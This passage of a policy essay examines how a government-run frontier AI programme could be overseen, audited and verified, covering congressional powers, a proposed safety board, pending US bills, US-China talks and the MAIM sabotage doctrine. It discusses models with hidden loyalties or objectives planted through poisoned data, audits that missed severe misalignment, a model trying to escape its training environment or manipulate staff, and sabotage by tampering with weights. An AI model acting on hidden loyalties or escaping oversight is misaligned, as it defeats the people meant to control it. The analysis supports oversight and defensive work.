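Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for suspicious content. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When only about one in 32 was poisoned, it still found one of them. In Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The fourth team, which failed, was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. But other researchers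 have passed traits between models through data that looks harmless, so finding nothing suspicious in the data would not prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

Real audits have also missed problems that nobody planted. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had not revealed the severe misalignment behind that summer's break-ins. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model that joined in simulated versions of those attacks, but ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of a problem.

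Auditors of a state-funded programme would need access to its training data, which officials would be especially reluctant to give to outsiders, and permission to test whether the model favoured the president. An inspector who works for the president might prefer to test it for loyalty to China instead.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is more hopeful about defence, partly because models from rival companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person and so can check each other. Merging the labs would remove this check.

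### Giving other branches their own AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest models, so that no small group has them to itself. Congressional investigators could use a model to search an agency's records of AI activity for illegal orders or check military software for hidden instructions. If the law required the Senate's consent for the most dangerous deployments, senators could use the results to decide whether to give it. Courts could use a model to examine technical evidence that judges would struggle to follow.

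If all these bodies used copies of the same model, any loyalty hidden in it would be present in every copy. Congress would do better to buy from a different developer than the army does, but it could not if a state project had absorbed all the developers. Each copy also gives spies another chance to steal the weights. Congress could reduce that risk by using the model through a secure service instead of holding the weights, but it would then need to be sure the executive branch could not read its questions or switch the service off.

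Computing power matters as much as access. If the executive branch can run a million copies of a model and Congress can run a hundred, Congress can check only a tiny part of what the million are doing. A law that shared access would therefore also have to give Congress its own computing budget and enough staff to understand what the models found.

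## How could a state AI programme be overseen?

Even if Congress had its own AI models, it would still have to act through the powers it has over any classified programme. It can refuse to fund the programme, question officials in closed hearings, create inspectors and safety boards, and pass laws for courts to enforce. Each of these powers has changed at least one secret programme, though usually later than it should have.

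### What Congress can already do

Congress sets the budgets of secret programmes in a secret document. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the bill's classified spending schedule has the force of law and that any senator may read it, subject to the committee's rules. During the Second World War, most members of Congress voted for the Manhattan Project's money without knowing what it was for. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into war spending, began asking about the project in 1943 but stopped when the war secretary asked him to.

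Congress has also cut off money for secret work. In 2003 it passed a law that ended Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for terrorists. But a classified part of the law let intelligence agencies continue some of the research.

A frontier AI project would be harder to hide than a data-mining tool. The administration asked for $81.9 billion for national intelligence in 2027, so a project costing $100 billion a year would more than double that budget. It would be easier to hide in the defence budget, which is over ten times larger.

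The intelligence committees, which Congress set up in the 1970s after revelations of domestic spying and assassination plots, can see much of what the public cannot, but they depend on agencies to tell them what to look for. The CIA began its secret interrogation programme in 2002 but did not brief the full Senate committee until 2006. In its 2026 report, the committee complained that barriers between the most restricted military and intelligence space programmes impede its oversight. An AI project that served both the military and intelligence agencies could have the same problem.

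A well-informed oversight committee is not always cautious. From 1946 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had expert staff and a legal right to know about the nuclear programme, but its chairman, Brien McMahon, used his position to urge Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

Inspectors general can read an agency's files and question its staff, but they can only recommend changes. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general criticised the interrogation programme, and the agency suspended its harshest methods for some weeks before resuming most of them. The defence secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must tell Congress.

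Judges can review secret work too. A special court has approved foreign intelligence surveillance since 1978. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been breaking the court's limits on searching Americans' phone records for almost three years. For several months afterwards, the court made the agency seek approval for each search. This was a real penalty, but the judges learned of the violations only because the government reported them.

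The closest thing to a safety regulator for secret work is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but it can reject them. In 2013 the director of the Los Alamos laboratory stopped most work at its plutonium facility because of weak protection against accidental chain reactions, a problem the board's staff had criticised. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to its sites by order, and Congress had to strengthen the law to restore it.

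### Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven features to make a single American AGI project less dangerous: reporting rules, pause rules, a board with legal power, audits and risk estimates, a geopolitics division, research on verifying treaties, and limits on automated research. She does not say whether the government should start such a project. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Nobody has tried the whole design, so the evidence for it is those experts' judgement and the record of the nuclear, aviation and factory rules it borrows from.

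The reporting rules would require technical staff to update the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. Staff would also report each time a model's effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set amount. OpenAI's framework called for new tests after twofold growth, Anthropic's after fourfold and Google DeepMind's after sixfold. Staff would do the same whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The list would include abilities well short of those that would trigger a pause, to give leaders some warning.

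Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel like CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel from outside their chain of command, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. Someone else could present their case to keep them anonymous. She also wants stronger whistleblower protections.

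Under the pause rules, even a junior engineer on the night shift who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could have the run stopped at once by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear about it a few hours later, and the board would decide whether training could resume. The president could also order a pause.

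Toyota gives its production workers a similar power to stop the line. In an AI project, a spy could abuse this power to sabotage the work, but senior staff would have to approve any pause longer than about an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the risk is worth accepting, since nobody can rule out a very rapid loss of control.

The board would also have to approve each new stage of a model's development in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests checkpoints before training starts, after the first stage of training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gains access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. More than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much stronger than those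 of 2025, so the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

Congress would give the board its powers by law. Its members would be civilian experts. They might be chosen like the five members of the nuclear facilities board, who are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The new board would judge only whether a step was technically safe, not how to use AI against an adversary. Qualified people might be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

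Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that staff followed the rules and would try to show how the project's safety methods could fail. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Its members would not decide how to respond to the risk, so they would have less reason to adjust their estimates to suit a decision. The first estimates might be little better than guesses, since experts disagree enormously.

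The geopolitics division would track Chinese progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model, a threat of war or an attempted coup inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate it from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster, much as the US Air Force overestimated Soviet missiles. A national laboratory would study ways to check whether countries were complying with an AI treaty.

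Finally, the board would limit how much authority AI systems working as researchers could have and how much they could speed up the project. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. These limits look more urgent than when she proposed them, now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development.

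### Could a board stop a project thought vital to survival?

The design's weakest point is that officials would have to obey the board even when they believed that stopping could lose them a war. Requiring the board's approval before the project can advance helps. If four of five members had to agree, two doubters could block the next stage without ordering anyone to stop.

Outsiders have occasionally stopped work that a president or the military considered essential. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger soldiers. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, and he gave the mills back. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, the plant that made plutonium cores for American nuclear weapons, over suspected environmental crimes. Production stopped later that year because of safety problems and never resumed.

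Neither case closely matches a state AI programme. The steel mills belonged to private companies, and a president would have a stronger claim to control a military project that the government owned. Rocky Flats closed as the Cold War was ending, when the United States already had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons.

The hydrogen bomb is a more worrying precedent. Truman ordered work to proceed three months after the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme. Even if the advisers had held a legal veto, it might not have lasted long, because Senator McMahon and his allies in Congress would have tried to repeal it. Even the Navy, whose safety engineers could refuse a waiver, sent the submarine *Scorpion* to sea with its safety work unfinished.

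A president would also have quieter ways around an AI board. He could nominate people who shared his views, leave seats empty, or try to dismiss members, as President Trump did in 2025 with one of the NRC's five commissioners. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents seeking to remove the heads of independent agencies. The board would also depend on the government for intelligence about the rival. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that fear of falling behind could influence the board's judgement of what was safe.

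A board could therefore probably delay a project for weeks, but not for years if the president and Congress both wanted to continue. Supporters of presidential control would add that five unelected experts should not decide a question of national survival. Congress could partly meet that objection by letting the president overrule the board in writing, as long as he immediately sent his reasons to the intelligence committees. This would reduce the board's formal power, but might make Congress less likely to abolish it in a crisis. Congress could also ban spending on a new stage without the board's approval or a written override, so that officials who ignored the board would be spending illegally.

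### Asking Congress before AI takes over a job

The board would judge whether a model was safe to build and use inside the project. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* covers the government's later use of AI. It proposes that Congress ban AI by default from certain sensitive government work, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the United States. The president would have to ask Congress to approve each system.

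The proposal is modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system could do the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. A system could, for example, combine purchased data, security camera footage and mortgage applications to find thousands of unnoticed crimes. A malicious government could use such a system against its political opponents but not its friends, perhaps without breaking any law.

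A request to Congress would describe the system, its safeguards and test results, who could use it, and which later changes would be allowed. Congress could negotiate over the details before voting on an ordinary bill. It could set the approval to expire on a fixed date, or to end automatically if officials broke its conditions. Officials and suppliers who deliberately ignored the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. A new congressional office, with separate staff for each party and its own secure computers, would examine the evidence.

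Congress may be too slow and divided to judge complicated technology. The Institute for Law & AI accepts this concern but considers unchecked automation of the executive branch worse. Congress could also give up on detailed review and pass one broad approval. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it authorised military force in a single short resolution, which presidents then used for two decades in countries the resolution didn't mention.

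The proposal does less to address loss of control. Congress would approve testing and development in advance, so the president would not need further approval before training a dangerous model. The suggested list of sensitive work also leaves out using AI to build better AI. A state programme would still need something like Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints.

### The 2027 intelligence bill

The AI title of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would require notice, whereas the Institute for Law & AI would require consent. Under section 705, the Director of National Intelligence would have to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it. The committees could object or threaten the agency's budget, but the agency would not need their approval.

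Under three other sections, the director would review how agencies use AI to choose lethal targets, require labels on AI output that informs those choices, and issue guidance on AI agents. The bill would also pay for research on whether the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, and how their systems might interact with an adversary's.

Section 704 could bring in some external scrutiny by having the NSA's AI security centre offer academic and private researchers a test facility to examine models before deployment. Another section would start a three-year pilot in which the centre shares intelligence about threats with frontier developers. Section 711, which could affect Grok, would ban models found to have generated sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, unless the agency added safeguards or the supplier fixed the problem.

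Most of these provisions treat intelligence agencies as users of AI. None sets rules for an agency that trains its own frontier model or gives anyone the power to stop a training run.

### Would the pending AI bills bind the government?

Congress has five other proposals that bear on the question. None had become law by 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Would it bind a government developer? |
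|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans and undergo independent audits | Almost certainly not |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and later revised | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Probably not |
| MONITOR Act, introduced in December | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Probably not, especially if it released nothing |
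| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Federal safety standards, with government testers inside companies | Probably not |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, introduced in June | Limits on the Defense Department's use of AI | Yes, but only on how it uses AI |

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the clearest example of AI legislation that would probably not cover a state programme. It defines a developer as having had more than $50 million in gross revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, and an agency funded by Congress would be unlikely to qualify. Like California's law, the draft also excludes risks from lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

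The revenue test would also exempt a conviction-funded lab that has neither sales nor a large affiliate, even from the incident reports that California requires. The draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so the lab might have fewer duties than it does now. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws.

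Seven weeks later, the draft's sponsors turned its core into the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one cosponsor said the bill focused only on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. If the bill kept the draft's definitions, it would exempt a government developer for the same reasons.

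Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals and consider SAFE AI the strongest. Each of the three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Under SAFE AI, testers would examine models before internal use as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders. CAISI, the department's testing unit, could also limit how fast a company's models improved. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately.

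Those powers would be very useful in a state programme, but the sponsors wrote SAFE AI with companies in mind. Rep. Sara Jacobs argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". A Pentagon project regulated by the Commerce Department would come close to policing itself, because both departments answer to the president. If the commerce secretary ordered the project to stop and the defence secretary refused, the president would decide.

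The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act is the exception because it applies directly to the Pentagon. Senator Adam Schiff, who also wrote the MONITOR Act, introduced the bill on 8 June, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. Schiff's office says it would forbid the department to remove people from decisions to use nuclear weapons and would protect staff who report safety violations. The bill would not regulate how the Pentagon trains a model.

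Congress could bind government developers. In 1992 it let states fine federal sites, including nuclear weapons plants, for breaking hazardous waste laws. An AI law could likewise count federal agencies as developers and put a body outside the president's direct control in charge of testing their models. That body would need enough money and staff with security clearances. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a rule against releasing untested models is limited by CAISI's capacity to test them. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what its predecessor could receive in 2024.

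Quick passage is unlikely. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These bills face the same 3 January deadline as the whistleblower bills.

### What a government could do that companies cannot

A government that paid for frontier AI could pause without losing customers. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, by contrast, let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single state project could set one standard for pausing, with no domestic rival to exploit its caution. The government would still have to pay for idle staff and equipment, but it could lend the chips to safety researchers during a pause.

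A government could also control who gets computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct the supply of chips and data centres to the government's project. Private labs would then stay in private hands but be unable to train frontier models. Lawyers dispute whether the Act gives the president this power, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If it does, the government could do what no company can do to its rivals, and stop private labs from getting ahead while its own project paused.

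Direct control of chips could also help a safety board enforce its decisions. Congress could put one agency in charge of the data centres and another in charge of training the models, much as Schneier and Sanders want to separate the two. The data-centre agency would supply chips for a new training run only with the board's approval or a written override from the president. Its engineers could see how much computing power a run was using, so the board would not have to rely on the developers' word.

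The president could still appoint loyal people to run both agencies. He could also use his control of chips to deny computing power to researchers who criticised the project, or to Congress's investigators. A law that gave the government control of chips would therefore need to reserve some for people outside the executive branch.

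## Could rival state programmes agree on limits?

A safety board would find it easier to pause an American state project if China had agreed to pause its own. Governments can make such an agreement by treaty, which companies cannot sign, and competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. If each government ran a single project, there would also be fewer parties to watch. Two states would need to check only on each other, whereas ten labs all checking on one another would form 45 pairs.

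But governments can also agree to limits on labs they don't own. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, obliges its members to let international inspectors into private chemical plants, and the inspectors have made thousands of visits. A treaty on AI could cover private data centres in the same way.

State control would also create two obstacles to agreement. A government that classifies its programme hides the facts a rival needs to check, and a military that relies on a model to plan battles or break into networks gives up more by accepting a limit than a company that sells the model to accountants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that rivals have limited their weapons when they shared an extreme danger, but that a state may refuse to do so if it can't trust others to comply. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union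 broke it on a huge scale.

### What would inspectors have to check?

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that during training. So:

operations = number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × seconds of training

With 100,000 of these chips, a developer would reach the limit in about 290 days. The site would draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites, and on small ones that a government might link together. Newer chips shorten these times, and better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so the two sides would have to keep lowering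 the limit.

| Method | What it can reveal | Would it work at a classified site? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the factory and when they are sold | How much computing power a country could have | Mostly, because nobody has to enter the site, but it misses smuggled chips |
| Chips that report their location | Whether declared chips have moved | Poorly, if the site has no outside connection |
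| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are, and how big | Yes, but not what they are computing |
| Inspections of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Only if the host lets inspectors in |
| Hardware that reports on training | Roughly what the chips have been doing | Not yet |

Hardware that reports on training would be the most useful verification method, because it comes closest to directly measuring what the agreement limits. In one design, each chip regularly saves a short fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer later gives inspectors a log of the training run, and the inspectors repeat a small part of the run and check whether the fingerprints match. But chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so an honest developer might fail the check. Developers also repeat some operations for good reasons, which makes it harder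 to account for all of a chip's time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests ways to get around both problems and to look for hidden backdoors in the hardware.

Backdoors are a problem of trust as well as engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A military would be even more suspicious of a rival's monitoring device on the computers that run its most secret model.

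*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections can often replace them. This is encouraging for commercial data centres, but entry is what the host of a classified site is least willing to allow.

### Counting warheads that nobody could see

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia brought into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Neither country wanted the other to see how its warheads were built, so inspections worked like this:

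1. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, with a serial number for each one.
2. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host told them how many warheads were on each missile there.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The host put covers over the warheads and opened the nose of the missile, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.
5. If the host claimed that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

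The third step made cheating risky. If a country had hidden extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, one inspection would have had a 10% chance of finding them. Ten inspections, the treaty's yearly limit at bases with deployed weapons, would have had a 65% chance, and twenty an 88% chance. The two sides carried out 328 inspections of all kinds before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The method protected secrets well, but it could not survive a collapse in relations, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

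A military could adapt this method to a classified data centre. It could list its chips by serial number, let inspectors choose which racks to count, and cover the screens. Inspectors could then confirm a limit on the number of chips but not on training, because a rack looks much the same whether it is running a model for soldiers or training a new one. They could also check that the site lacked the very fast cables that join thousands of chips for pretraining, but reinforcement learning can be done with fewer of these cables. State programmes could therefore probably verify limits on hardware well before limits on how it is used.

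*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests using AI as the inspector. A model would read the code and commands at the site and report only whether anyone was building a dangerous new system, so no human visitor would learn any secrets. The paper calls the idea speculative. Both governments would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and auditors cannot yet reliably find a loyalty that someone has hidden in a model.

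### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

The main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends much less on trust. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data) wrote the paper. They argue that a country building a superintelligent AI would endanger every other country if it lost control of the AI, and could dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project. Because sabotage is fairly easy, each country should expect its own attempt to build superintelligence to fail, so none will make a serious one.

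They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. A state could start with spying and move up through four more drastic steps:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to attack.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with the data or weights so that the model turns out worse than expected.
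3. **Open cyberattacks.** Attackers disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles destroy the data centre or its power plant, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this is unlikely to be necessary.
5. **Wider conflict.** The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

On this view, an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite attack. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a desert compound that satellites could easily spot and whose researchers would include many Chinese nationals. China would try to stop the project rather than wait for it to succeed or lose control of its AI. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and China could still sabotage the site during construction.

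Commercial labs are less obvious targets because their data centres also serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare such services and attack only projects that threaten the balance of power. They hope the threat of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections, since a country that could prove its data centre was harmless would have less to fear. Inspections would be part of MAIM rather than an alternative to it. But a military that feared attack would be reluctant to give inspectors a list of data centres, because an enemy could use it to choose targets.

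Sabotage deters a country only if its leaders know it could happen to them. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attacker. But a government that blames bad luck for a failed run has no reason to change its plans. A rival's progress is also hard to detect. Satellites can find a huge data centre but not a better training method, which might let a smaller, hidden site do the same work.

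A rival would also have to decide when to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that does AI research without humans, but labs are approaching that point gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. A rival that attacked early might start a conflict over a project that would have failed anyway, but if it waited, the project might succeed first. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls setting thresholds and watching rivals "wicked problems", meaning open-ended ones with no purely technical solution.

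The gravest objection to MAIM, raised in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that it relies on threats that could lead to military escalation. The paper adds that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable between nuclear powers. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

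Countries that attacked a rival's nuclear programme have mostly just delayed it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme. If a state responded to an attack on its AI project in the same way, a later treaty would be harder to verify. Sabotage might also make loss of control more likely, if corrupted training data produced a model that was still capable but behaved in ways its developers did not expect.

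### What the United States and China wrote down

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about limits on training. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

A near miss that spring showed why rival states might want to agree on limits. An American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to intercept it when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. CNN broke the story on 18 September, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the near miss to the talks.

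Xi visited Washington the following week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "SI", or super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

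The two governments' agreed wording does not define an incident, specify who will run the channel or set a deadline for reporting. Huxiu described the channel as still a concept in late September, with no agreement on who would decide what counted as a serious threat. The two militaries separately promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Whether officials answer a call may matter more than the technology. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

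Trade negotiators mainly coordinate the AI talks, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University, which sees this as practical because those teams already meet often. But the American trade representative said chip export controls were not on the September agenda, Huxiu notes. The talks therefore left out chips, which a verifiable limit would probably have to start with.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same article reports that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military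 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

No written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contains that promise, though China's account called for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the promise would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer examines each target or approves a list of five hundred. The White House's account of a 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden was narrower but clearer. It recorded that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

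### The UN and autonomous weapons

On 21 November in Geneva, the 128 parties to a UN treaty on conventional weapons agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that they have two years to suggest rules, which may or may not be legally binding. Any text will need consensus, so a single country can block it.

More than 100 countries wanted a binding law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a treaty within a year, but Russia's objections prevented that, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. The two-year deadline is therefore a compromise, but the countries with the most advanced weapons gave up very little.

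Countries that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. That produced a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check. A drone that needs a soldier's permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the requirement. Even strict rules would limit how armies use weapons, but not which models they train.

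### Which agreements need the labs?

Militaries could keep the promises about autonomous weapons and human involvement without the labs' cooperation, but the labs can make those promises easier or harder to break. OpenAI, for example, says it keeps its models in the cloud and off drones.

An incident channel would let rival governments warn each other when an AI model escapes. As long as private companies build frontier models, a government may learn of an escape only when a company reports it. Officials in a state-funded programme would know sooner, but they would have to tell a rival that a classified model had escaped, and perhaps what it could do.

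A limit on training would need the most help from companies to verify. Chipmakers know where they sent their chips, cloud firms know how much computing power each customer uses, and labs hold the training logs. Some labs already publish evidence that a rival state can read, such as loss curves. A classified programme would share none of this information unless a treaty required it.

The two governments would therefore do better to start counting chips while most of them are still in commercial data centres. Inspectors could visit those buildings without seeing military secrets, and both sides would have a record of where the chips were before they moved to classified sites.
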